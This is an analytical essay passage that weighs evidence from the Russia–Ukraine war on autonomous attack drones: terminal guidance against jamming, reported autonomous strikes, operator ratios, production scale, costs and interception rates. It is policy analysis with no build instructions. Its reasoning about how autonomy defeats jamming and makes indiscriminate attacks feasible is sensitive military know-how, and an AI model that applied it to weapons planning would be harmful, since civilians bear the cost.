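Most small attack drones send video to a pilot and receive commands by radio. Jammers break this link, often in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's equipment. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes how the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, can continue an attack without the link. Once the operator locks onto a target, the onboard computer follows that shape in the camera image and corrects the flight path. The software tracks a moving shape that stands out from the background, without identifying it as a tank or a tractor.

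According to CSIS, final guidance is standard on every mass-produced version of the Molniya drone, and Russia launched about 2,200 drones of one version in September 2025. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports another CSIS study, based on dozens of interviews, which found that final guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the middle of each range, a pilot hits about five times as many targets with the same number of flights. Each drone still needs its own pilot, so the operator ratio stays the same.

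In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January. It also described a trial in which drones had to fly two kilometers, find a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it. The pilots had to take their hands off the controls, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, and a maker passed if its drone hit the vehicle in two of three attempts. Six of the seven makers passed. The standard was modest, because a drone with an even chance of hitting on each attempt would pass half the time.

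Both armies also get around jamming by flying some drones on a thin optical fiber, which carries the video and commands and leaves no radio signal to jam. CSIS notes that the cable adds weight, leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight. A pilot also stays in control until the end, so the cable does not change the ratio of operators to drones. If cables worked everywhere, jamming would be a much weaker reason to remove people from the decision. But a drone cannot fly farther than its cable reaches, and Ukraine wants to strike supply routes and command posts well behind the front. Jamming is especially heavy there, and tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* reports that Ukraine already uses AI to guide some of its medium-range drones to such targets.

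Jamming therefore gives both armies a reason, unrelated to mass killing, to buy autonomy. Russell's argument depends on somebody developing the software and paying for its production, and a defender who succeeds in jamming the enemy's drones adds to the demand.

### Recognizing types of target

Software can now recognize tanks, artillery, vehicles and soldiers from much farther away. The Decoder reports that the range was 300 meters at first and has more recently been about one kilometer in combat, or two kilometers in the best conditions. The operator still decides what to attack but spends less time searching.

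Ukraine has taken automation furthest in air defense. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes an interceptor drone that automates 95 percent of the process of destroying a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The operator picks a target from a display and orders the strike, and the interceptor does the rest. The figure refers to steps in the process, so it does not mean that one operator can handle twenty times as many interceptors. Machines are also easier to trust in air defense, because little else in the sky over a city looks like a Shahed. In 2017 Russell told Crowder that a treaty might permit autonomy in aerial combat, where he thought the danger of mass destruction was smaller.

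### Choosing a target within an area

Ukraine may have used drones that chose their own targets as early as 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says that ten quadcopters flew to an area near Chasiv Yar, searched it with onboard AI and attacked what they found, with no link to their operators. People later flew ordinary drones over the area and, he says, saw a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. There is no film of the attack, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the government has not confirmed it. According to 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Ukraine never repeated the test because its rules in effect forbid AI from making the final decision to strike.

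Russia has gone further with the V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian military intelligence says can search for and select targets by itself (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). The drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained mobile-network modems, which could have given an operator some control. Those from October and November had no means of communication, according to CSIS. Such a drone has no link to jam, and nobody can correct it or call it back.

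CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a decision the drones made as a group. But the first known V2Us without modems appeared months later, so an operator may have taken part.

In the case with the most physical evidence, a Russian drone exploded at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarized in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drone had a camera but no antenna through which an operator could have controlled it.

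Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna alone does not prove that a drone chooses its own target, since it can follow a programmed route to a fixed point. The onboard computer, which the Russians had not encrypted, was more revealing. Ukrainian specialists found stored images of the terrain and code that, they said, showed which objects the drone would recognize and attack, including propane tanks. They concluded that people had sent the drone to that gas station and that it had picked out a tank there by itself. It missed and hit the wall of a nearby building.

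The findings come from one side in the war, and the published photographs show two similar drones that failed to explode, not the one that killed the civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) states the conclusion in its title without qualification. According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS was more careful, telling the *Times* that this would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings were confirmed.

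If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon, because nobody chose the tank. But its target was easy to find, since a propane tank is large and doesn't move, and somebody had to choose the gas station and load the images for the route. Step 1 of Russell's argument was true of this drone once it was in the air, but people had to do a good deal of work before each attack.

Ukraine is testing similar software in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, cited by Meduza. This seems to conflict with the defense ministry's assurance that a person always decides, unless the ministry does not count tests. No deaths have been reported from the tests.

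### How small the autonomous share is

In June 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises the Ukrainian government on drones, wrote that both sides were in the early stages of combat-testing software that chose its own targets. By October, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, he was reporting that Ukraine detected dozens of Molniya drones a day near Zaporizhzhia that could navigate by landmarks and find targets on their own.

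If "dozens" means about 50 a day, that is 1,500 a month. Russia was aiming in late 2025 for deliveries of up to 500,000 small attack drones a month, so the autonomous ones would be about 0.3 percent of that. The estimate could be too low, because Beskrestnov was describing one part of the front, or too high, because some of the drones he counted may have been autonomous only in navigation. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* reports that a deputy commander in Ukraine's air force said in October that the extent of Russia's use of AI was hard to assess.

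The share of AI drones in Ukraine was no larger when it began buying them. In 2024 it bought 10,000 drones with AI features, The Decoder reports, or 0.5 percent of the roughly two million drones it made that year. Most of the 10,000 probably had only final guidance. In November 2025 the developer Yaroslav Azhnyuk told the BBC (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*) that thousands of automated interceptors could be in place by the end of 2026. Even 5,000 would equal only about 0.1 percent of the 4.5 million small attack drones that Ukrainian companies were making a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

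These percentages come from the start of the technology's spread, so they are a poor guide to its limits. Final guidance was also rare in 2024.

### Groups, and the people behind them

Israel was the first state to use a drone swarm in combat, in May 2021, according to Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones*. Five years later, RUSI, a London defense institute, judged in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that swarms had worked in live-fire trials but that nobody had used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. Russia's V2U drones fly in groups of up to six or seven. CSIS infers that they recognize one another by sight instead of by radio, but cannot confirm it.

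Manufacturers' announcements are a poor guide to whether software can replace the operator. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that its swarms reached the front.

Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer has a much longer combat record, with more than 100,000 missions flown since April 2024, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The operator sets the objective, and the software divides the tasks among the drones. A reconnaissance drone typically maps the route, and the bomb-carrying drones work out their order of attack. People approve the strikes, so these drones can count as a swarm without being autonomous weapons.

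Swarmer's software cuts the crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and a drone operator, according to Defense One (2025). An officer told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that his unit usually flew three drones at a time. Other units had flown up to eight, and the company had tested 25 and planned to test more than 100. The table shows operator ratios based on these figures, assuming that the crew stays at three for any number of drones and that the crew of nine also flew three drones.

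| Drones flown together | Crew | Drones per person | People needed to fly 10,000 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, without the software | 9 | 0.3 | 30,000 |
| 3, usual combat use | 3 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 8, largest combat use reported | 3 | 2.7 | 3,750 |
| 25, in a test | 3 | 8.3 | 1,200 |
| 100, planned test | 3 | 33 | 300 |

In ordinary use, then, the software cuts the crew by two-thirds, but each drone still needs one person. The earlier example of a million drones assumed a hundred drones per operator, which is far more than any number reported from combat and three times what the planned test would achieve.

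Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive, says that one operator could potentially control 20 or more drones, though in practice the number is lower. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025), he argues that the main limit is now physical preparation rather than software, because each drone needs a team. He sells the software, so he has no obvious reason to understate what it can do. If he is right, the ground crew would soon set the limit, as the bottleneck rule predicts, and better software would do little more to reduce the number of people needed. Early missions also hit a technical limit by overloading the communication networks, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

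A ban on autonomous weapons would require a person to approve every strike, but it would not by itself prevent very large attacks by small crews. Suppose software did all the flying and searching, and a person took 30 seconds to check each target. One person could approve 120 strikes an hour, and 84 people could approve 10,000, so a force could pass Russell's threshold with people at least nominally in charge. However, every drone would need a working video link, which would leave such attacks much more exposed to jamming.

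### Why people still choose the targets

Rob Lee, a specialist on the Russian military at the American Foreign Policy Research Institute, said in December 2026 that Russia was using AI on Molniya drones to attack Zaporizhzhia and on Geran drones, its version of the Shahed, to attack Kyiv. But automatic target recognition still made many errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*.

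Telling friend from foe is one of the hardest tasks. Both armies use Soviet-designed armored vehicles and civilian trucks, so a vehicle's type does not reveal whose it is. An operator knows where friendly units are supposed to be and can ask when in doubt, while a drone without a link has only the information loaded before takeoff. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that errors could build up over a 200-kilometer flight until the drone endangered its own side's troops or civilians. He expected operators to remain necessary into the medium term, if only to bring the drone to the right area.

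The enemy also changes what the software sees. Developers train recognition software to spot decoys and camouflage, but *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* reports that people in Zaporizhzhia now stretch plastic tarpaulins over gas tanks so that drones will not recognize the shape. The Institute for the Study of War observed in June 2025 that people had to retrain such models for new or complicated surroundings. One retrained model can go to every drone, but somebody first has to notice the change, collect new images and test the result. RUSI cites an estimate that drones need changes to their software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to stay effective.

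Some of the reluctance to replace operators comes from rules rather than the software. Ukraine limits what its developers may field, so its record understates what is possible. Russia appears to accept more civilian deaths in its experiments, so its drones are a better measure of what the software can do. Yet Russia still plans to rely on people. CSIS reports that Russia expects to need about a million drone specialists by 2030 for civilian and military work combined, most of them operators, technicians and similar staff.

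### Weapons that do not need to discriminate

Most of these difficulties would matter less to somebody who wanted to kill indiscriminately, as Choussat argued. The 2024 test near Chasiv Yar came close to that case, since the drones were supposed to destroy whatever they found in the area. The ten drones reportedly hit only about two soldiers and a truck, but nobody knows how many crashed, missed or found nothing to attack, and there may have been few people there to find. This is too little evidence to support either side.

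The Zaporizhzhia strike supports Choussat more clearly. The drone missed its target, which an army would count as a failure, but it still killed three people. A mistake that makes a weapon useless against a tank may not change the number of civilians it kills.

An indiscriminate weapon would still have to reach a populated area without satellite navigation, detect people, and get close to them among walls, trees and wires. The V2U seems able to navigate this way, and perhaps to detect vehicles and groups of people in the open. Removing the need to tell friend from foe therefore makes such a weapon considerably more feasible, and software now in use may be nearly adequate for a crude version. Preparing and launching the drones would still take as many people, whether the attacker was a murderer or an army.

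### Evidence that would settle the question

Step 2 of Russell's argument would be well supported if an army launched several hundred drones in combat, under jamming, with a few dozen people in total, and did so more than once. That total would have to include the people who prepared the drones as well as those who supervised them. Swarmer's planned test with more than 100 drones would help if the company published how many people did each job, though the test would not involve an enemy.

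McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, considers it plausible that hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on one battlefield within the next few years. The Russian and Ukrainian armies are short of soldiers and face constant jamming, so they have strong reasons to field such drones. If they still need a crew for every handful of drones after several more years of war, the obstacle is probably something that better software cannot remove.

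Outsiders may find it easier to count drone crews than to prove that a drone acted autonomously. A drone without a control link leaves no operator's log or video, as Small Wars Journal points out, and investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did only because the Russians had left a computer unencrypted. Crew sizes are harder to hide, since prisoners, recruitment figures and the armies' training plans all give some indication of them.

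## Can the machines be built as fast as the software is copied?

Even if software could replace every drone pilot, somebody would still have to build the drones. Step 3 of Russell's argument is that autonomous weapons are cheap to make in very large numbers and easy to store and move. Ukraine and Russia now make small attack drones by the million, which no country did when he first argued this. People still fly nearly all of these drones, but their production is the best test of the step so far.

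### Output in Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine had about ten drone makers when Russia invaded in February 2022 and now has several hundred. In 2023 its forces were using up to 10,000 cheap drones a month, according to estimates cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky met with skepticism when he promised a million a year, but factories made about two million in 2024 and 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. The government's target for 2026 was seven million. In July, Zelensky said that Ukraine was already making 10 million a year and planned to reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026).

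The 10 million may be partly a forecast. A month earlier, Zelensky had given it as the expected total for all of 2026, as Kostenko (2026) reports in *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to make 8 to 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones alone, which pilots steer using video from the drone's camera. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) adds that Ukraine makes even more bombers and interceptors than FPV drones. That would bring the total to at least 16 million, so either the claim about bombers and interceptors is wrong or Zelensky left many drones out of his figure.

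Government purchases fit Firsov's forecast. By October the defense ministry had signed contracts for 54 percent more FPV drones than in all of 2025, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026). At that pace the full-year total would be about twice the 2025 figure. The headline of Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) is misleading, because the almost 3.7-fold rise was in deliveries to the ministry's own procurement agency. Army units also buy drones with other money, so the agency's purchases can grow faster than national output.

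Ukraine's output of small drones has roughly doubled each year since 2024. Few arms industries have grown so fast, but doubling the number of copies of a program takes minutes.

In late 2025 Russia aimed to make up to 500,000 small attack drones a month. It makes far fewer of its long-range Geran drones, which can reach cities hundreds of kilometers from the front. In early 2026 Syrskyi, the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, said that Russia could make 404 drones of this type a day and planned to use up to 1,000, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Trud. In October Ukrainian military intelligence put Russia's total at about 10,000 a month, or 330 a day, including unarmed decoys and reconnaissance drones. About 6,000 of these were armed Gerans, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026).

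Output of armed Gerans seems to have grown little during 2026. UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026) reports the same agency's estimates of about 5,500 drones a month in March and 5,800 in August. These are all one side's estimates of its enemy's industry, and they don't always agree. NV's figure for jet-powered Gerans is 4,000 a month, while UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* gives 2,000.

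The drones that factories make by the million do not fly far. In an American competition in 2026, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometers, while in the previous round only 24 percent of drones had reached 10, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). An army in a trench war can launch from that distance every day, but anyone attacking a distant city would have to move the drones near it first or use long-range ones, which are much scarcer.

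China could probably outproduce both Ukraine and Russia. By 2023 the Chinese company DJI had all but cornered the market for small commercial drones and many of their parts, according to *Move Fast and Scale*, by former US deputy defense secretary Hicks and her speechwriter, Sherman. Ukraine and Russia build their millions of drones from cheap Chinese parts (Roblin 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). If Ukraine makes 10 million drones in 2026 and Russia meets its target, the two will need parts for about 16 million. China does not publish how many military drones it has, but its factories already supply the two armies and hobbyists around the world.

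### Two American programs

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced the Replicator program to offset China's advantage in numbers. By August 2025 it was to field thousands of autonomous systems cheap enough for commanders to risk losing. The name referred to repeating the purchasing process for other weapons, not to machines that copy themselves. The program cost about $1 billion over two years.

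The Congressional Research Service cites a former defense official as saying that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by the deadline. The Washington Times (2025) reached the same conclusion but noted that the exact number is classified. Officials told the trade site MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract. Two months before the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Congress of "enormous strides" toward fielding thousands, according to the magazine Responsible Statecraft.

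Hicks and Sherman say the program was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025. Outsiders cannot check this, because the two say they kept the details from the public so that China would not learn them. Money was part of the trouble, because Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed one for 2025. The systems were larger than Ukraine's small drones and included underwater vehicles, which are harder to make by the thousand. The Pentagon's use of "autonomous" also covers vehicles that only carry supplies or sensors, so the hundreds cannot be taken as a count of autonomous weapons.

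By November 2025 the Pentagon had moved Replicator to a new unit under US Special Operations Command, The Washington Times reported. A separate program, Drone Dominance, is closer to what Ukraine does. It is a two-year, $1.1 billion effort to buy small attack drones from companies that do well in a series of competitions called Gauntlets. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) says that it will field more than 200,000 "artificial intelligence-enabled" drones by 2027. Most appear to be piloted drones with some form of assistance.

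In June 2026 the department said it had ordered 30,000 drones, but Breaking Defense found that the program's website listed only 20,000. Roblin reports that by 25 August the website listed 22,320 ordered and 13,440 delivered. The contracts had required the whole order within four and a half months, but after more than five, only three of the 11 companies had finished. At 10 million drones a year, Ukraine makes 13,440 in about half a day.

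The price has not fallen as planned either. The plan was to cut it from $5,000 a drone to about $3,000. *The US Military's $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China* (Brest, 2026) reports a first order of 30,000 drones for about $150 million and a second of 60,000 for $300 million, or $5,000 each both times. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Plans $450 Million Buy For Drone Dominance's 'More Complex' Phase 3*, the Pentagon plans to spend at least $450 million on about 60,000 drones in the third phase. That is $7,500 each, though the total may include other equipment.

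The Pentagon would spend $900 million on 150,000 drones in these three phases. It expects to buy roughly 300,000 in all, so the other 150,000 would have to cost about $1,300 each to stay within the budget. Unless prices fall very sharply, it will need more money or get fewer drones.

American forces in the Middle East received few attack drones in 2026. The Pentagon announced in November that it had sent US Central Command more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems that year. About 1,300 were one-way attack drones and more than 24,000 were defenses against drones, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*.

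### What holds production back

Roblin blames the American companies' problems less on money than on a shortage of motors, batteries, computer chips and sensors from approved suppliers, because US law bars the armed forces from using the Chinese parts that made the Ukrainian and Russian expansion possible. The officials who designed the program knew this and placed large orders partly to encourage companies to build new parts factories. The second round was the first to exclude Chinese motors and battery packs.

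Zelensky says Ukraine's factories could double their output with foreign support, so the limit there seems to be money. The bottleneck therefore differs from country to country. China appears to have enough parts and money, and it could slow other countries' production by restricting exports, as it has done with some drone parts since 2023.

Explosives come from a separate industry that is slow to expand. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s, and the Army ordered a new plant in Kentucky only in 2024.

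Crews need drones to practice with before any war starts. Travis Metz, a senior official at the Defense Innovation Unit, which runs Drone Dominance, told Brest that the American requirement is "measured in hundreds of thousands just to train". The program's first two rounds bought 90,000 drones. Software that flies the drone might reduce pilot training, but people would still have to learn to prepare, launch and repair the machines.

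Transporting drones is difficult mainly at the end of the journey. If a packed drone weighed 5 kilograms, a million would weigh 5,000 metric tons, an ordinary load for a cargo ship. In a war with China, the ship would have to cross the Pacific, and crews would then have to spread the drones among many places within a few kilometers of the enemy.

### Why stockpiles go out of date

An army can keep artillery shells for decades. Small drones lose their value much sooner, because the enemy learns to jam their radios, disguise the targets their software recognizes or shoot them down. Metz wants manufacturers to deliver drones straight to soldiers, since they would quickly become outdated in a warehouse. The number of up-to-date drones that an army can hold, if it uses none, is roughly:

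usable stock = drones delivered per month × months that each stays useful

RUSI cites an estimate that drones need changes every six to twelve weeks. Even at twelve weeks, an army that kept a million drones fully up to date by replacing them would need about 4.3 million new ones a year. At $1,000 each, that is $4.3 billion every year instead of $1 billion once. Replacing only a $500 guidance module in each drone would cost about $2.2 billion a year, and a software update, if that were enough, would cost close to nothing.

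Updating the software takes little work. If connecting each drone took five minutes, a million drones would take about 83,000 hours, or twelve weeks for 175 people. But an update cannot add memory to an onboard computer, replace a radio limited to frequencies the enemy now jams, or restore a battery that has decayed in storage.

Russia's propeller-driven Geran long-range drones had become easy targets for Ukrainian machine-gun crews, so Russia turned to faster jet-powered versions. No software update could have given the older drones that speed. Russia launched only 180 of the jet-powered drones in all of 2025, UNN reports, and by August 2026 it was making about 3,000 a month. The switch shows how quickly a country at war can change what its factories make.

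An army can gain more by keeping its factories and designers ready than by filling warehouses. Ukraine's defense ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment of all kinds in the first eight months of 2026, or about 190 a month, according to UA.News. In the United States, the company Swarm Defense developed a prototype bomber drone in two and a half weeks, according to Shephard's *Pentagon's bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* (2026).

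Ageing matters most when the enemy adapts, so stored drones would lose much of their value for a war between armies, but less for an attack on a city whose people have no jammers or decoys.

### Prices in the forecasts and in the field

Ukraine's small piloted drones already cost about as much as an AK-47. Russell and his co-authors expected tiny autonomous drones to cost less than that. Adding a Ukrainian module for final guidance brings the cost of a piloted drone to roughly the $1,000 assumed earlier.

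American forces pay more. The Marine Corps bought about 8,000 small attack drones for $17 million, or about $2,100 each, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. Trud puts the cost of a Shahed-type drone at $20,000 to $70,000.

| Drone | Price of one | Price of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's estimate for a tiny autonomous drone | $100 | $100 million |
| Small drone with guidance module, as assumed earlier | $1,000 | $1 billion |
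| Small attack drone bought by the US Marine Corps | about $2,125 | $2.1 billion |
| Drone Dominance, first two rounds | $5,000 | $5 billion |
| Shahed-type long-range drone | $20,000–70,000 | $20–70 billion |

Aguirre's figure is a tenth of the realistic Ukrainian price, but it is for a much smaller machine that no army is known to have bought in bulk, so it could still be right. Even at $1,000 each, a million drones would cost about as much as the Pentagon spent on Replicator. A government could easily afford that, but few terrorist groups could.

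### Has anyone made millions of autonomous drones?

There is no public evidence that any country has made even hundreds of thousands of small, fully autonomous drones. Reports from Ukraine describe dozens a day on one part of the front. Hegseth wants to raise the American stockpile of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions, according to Defense News' *Pentagon looks for $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). The Pentagon uses the term "autonomous weapons" loosely. Hegseth is asking Congress for $50 billion in a special budget bill (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). At $5,000 each, that would buy 10 million small drones, but much of the money would presumably go to larger machines.

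This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a small autonomous drone shares most of its parts with a piloted one. Fitting 10 million drones, a year of Ukraine's output, with modules at $150 to $620 each would cost between $1.5 billion and $6.2 billion. Software that finds its own targets might need a better onboard computer than these modules contain, and nobody has shown that factories can supply 10 million of those a year. But a country with an industry like Ukraine's already has the airframe factories that Russell thought only governments could create.

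### Could AI speed up the factories?

Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up the manufacture of drones as well as improve their design. So far there is little evidence of AI speeding up manufacture. NV reports that Russia has greatly enlarged the automated assembly lines at Alabuga, the center of its Geran production, but factories have used such lines for decades, and NV does not mention AI. Ukraine expanded its drone production much more, mainly through hundreds of companies whose workers assemble drones by hand.

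Better assembly would help only up to a point. If assembly makes up a quarter of a drone's cost, robots that did it for a tenth of the price would cut the total by less than a quarter. Such robots would also have done little for the American companies that fell behind in 2026, which were waiting for parts. To raise output many times over, AI would have to help build and run the plants that make motors, batteries and chips, and those plants are expensive, slow to build and often already highly automated.

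Amodei is thinking of AI systems far more capable than today's, perhaps directing robots that can build factories. Slow progress so far does not rule that out. The first signs would probably be parts factories that take months instead of years to open, or drone output that grows much faster than the workforce.

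## How many get through, and how many people do they kill?

Whether a stock of millions of drones could kill on a mass scale depends on step 4 of Russell's argument, that defenses will not stop most of them. It also depends on what happens when one gets through, since it may hit an empty field. A simple model separates the two:

deaths = drones launched × share that reach a target × deaths per arrival

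Kallenborn's 39,000 drones would kill as many people as the Nagasaki bomb only if every drone got through and each killed one person. If half got through and one in ten of those killed someone, they would kill 1,950 people. The wars of 2025 and 2026 provide figures for both rates, though most come from armed forces with reason to overstate their own performance.

### Long-range drones over Ukraine

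The longest record is of the Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, mixed with unarmed decoys. Marcus Welsch, a data analyst, compiles the Ukrainian air force's reports of these attacks. His *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XII* lists about 54,700 drones in 2025, five times as many as in 2024. Ukraine stopped 98 percent of them in February 2025 but only 80 percent in October, so the share that got through rose tenfold, from 2 percent to 20. Defenses then recovered before weakening again.

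| Month | Share stopped | Drones not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 98% | 90 |
| October 2025 | 80% | more than 1,000 |
| May 2026 | 91.5% | 634 |
| October 2026 | 75% | 1,614 |

The recovery came even though Russia launched 7,503 drones in May 2026, more than in any earlier month. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which helps publish Welsch's monitor, credits new defenses designed specifically to stop drones. The autumn setback came from Russia's faster jet-powered drones. In October, Ukraine shot down 89 percent of the ordinary Shaheds but only 66 percent of the jet-powered ones, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026).

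The October 2026 row covers only armed drones that Ukraine destroyed. The other rows include decoys and probably drones that jamming sent off course, so the real decline was smaller than the one in the table. By the last week of November, Ukraine was stopping about 83 percent of all drones, decoys included, and 77.4 percent of jet-powered drones (UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*).

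A drone that gets past the defenses may still miss. Of the 1,052 drones and missiles that got through in December 2025, 130 missed and the rest struck 420 different targets. According to CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October*, 15 to 20 percent of Shaheds hit something in late 2025.

So far the largest attacks on Ukraine have done worse than the smaller ones, although Russell's argument implies that very large attacks should overwhelm the defenders. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*, found that Ukraine stopped 93 to 96 percent of the drones in three major attacks in June and July, compared with a June average of 90.1 percent. The Institute for Science and International Security reported in *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* that a year earlier, in some of the biggest attacks of the summer, only about 3 percent of the drones hit anything.

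Size may not be the reason, because the biggest waves mostly went to Kyiv, which has the best defenses, while smaller attacks often hit towns near the front, where drones fly a short distance and defenders have little time. The largest attack of 2025 involved 810 drones, and Russell was thinking of tens of thousands. Every defense has limited interceptors and crews, and once they are all busy, each additional drone gets through. Nobody has yet launched enough drones at Kyiv to show how many that would take.

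These attacks also haven't tested cooperation among drones. A US Air Force officer, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, points out that what the press calls Russian swarms are usually many separate drones sent at single targets. Drones that shared information might do better against defenses, though the communication demands described earlier would grow with their number.

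### Israel, the Gulf, Russia and the front line

Israel has stopped a larger share. Its military said that none of the roughly 170 drones Iran launched in April 2024 entered Israeli territory, and that more than 99 percent of the thousand or so launched in June 2025 failed to get through. Those drones had to fly more than 1,000 kilometers, which gave Israeli and allied aircraft hours to find them.

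The Gulf states had much less warning in the 2026 war with Iran. The Week's *A killer robot revolution* reports that defenders shot down most Iranian drones, but that others hit American bases and radar stations across the region and damaged energy plants in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A strike on a base in Kuwait in April killed six American service members.

Ukraine's long-range drones face similar odds over Russia. RUSI estimates that Ukraine must send 100 to 150 for about ten to get through (Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025)), or 7 to 10 percent.

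Choussat says that 75 percent of some types of small front-line drones never reach their targets, but doesn't name the types. By Syrskyi's figures, drones hit about 81,500 targets in 304,000 missions in November 2025, so about 73 percent of the missions hit nothing. Some of those missions were reconnaissance flights, so the hit rate for attack drones was higher.

Ukraine claims to stop an even larger share of Russia's drones. It says it shot down 7,225, or 91 percent, of the 7,947 Molniya and Lancet drones that Russia used near the front between 29 October and 4 November 2026. (The Lancet is an older and more expensive attack drone.) Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) cautions that the figures cover one week, come from one side and do not show how Ukraine brought the drones down. Even if the figures are accurate, more than 700 drones got through in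 a week along a single front.

### Jammers, guns, interceptor drones, lasers and nets

On a night in November 2024, Ukraine shot down 76 Russian drones and lost track of another 95, probably because jamming had sent them astray, according to Ukrinform's *Russians launch record number of drones overnight*. Autonomous drones have no link to jam, so they would weaken jamming, which Choussat calls the most important defense of the war. Interception rates for piloted drones therefore probably overstate how many autonomous ones the same defenses would stop.

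Ukraine shoots down jet-powered drones mainly with fighter aircraft, including F-16s and Mirages, supported by anti-aircraft guns and teams with shoulder-fired missiles. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* reports that these defenses brought down almost 60 percent of Geran-4 drones, a jet model, over three months and 80 percent in individual attacks. Fog and a shortage of missiles reduced the share shot down.

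Interceptor drones account for much of Ukraine's improvement since late 2025. UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that some crews told the BBC the newest Russian drones were too fast for them. But Ukraine is testing faster interceptors, and a few models have already shot down dozens of jet-powered drones. Each side has needed about a year to counter the other's last improvement, so a single month's interception rate is a poor guide to the next war.

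Lasers are a newer way to shoot down drones. Israel's military disclosed in May 2025 that prototypes had shot down dozens of drones launched by Hezbollah. A laser uses only electricity, so it does not run out of ammunition, but it can hit only one drone at a time and loses power in cloud and rain. No army has used lasers against hundreds of drones at once.

Patrols guard the nets over roads near the front and shoot down drones where they can. Nets are cheap and need no electricity or trained crew, but somebody has to put them up before the attack. Choussat doubts that nets or weapons that disable electronics could cover a whole city. Buildings there also leave interceptors without a clear shot, and falling debris endangers residents.

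### Cost exchange

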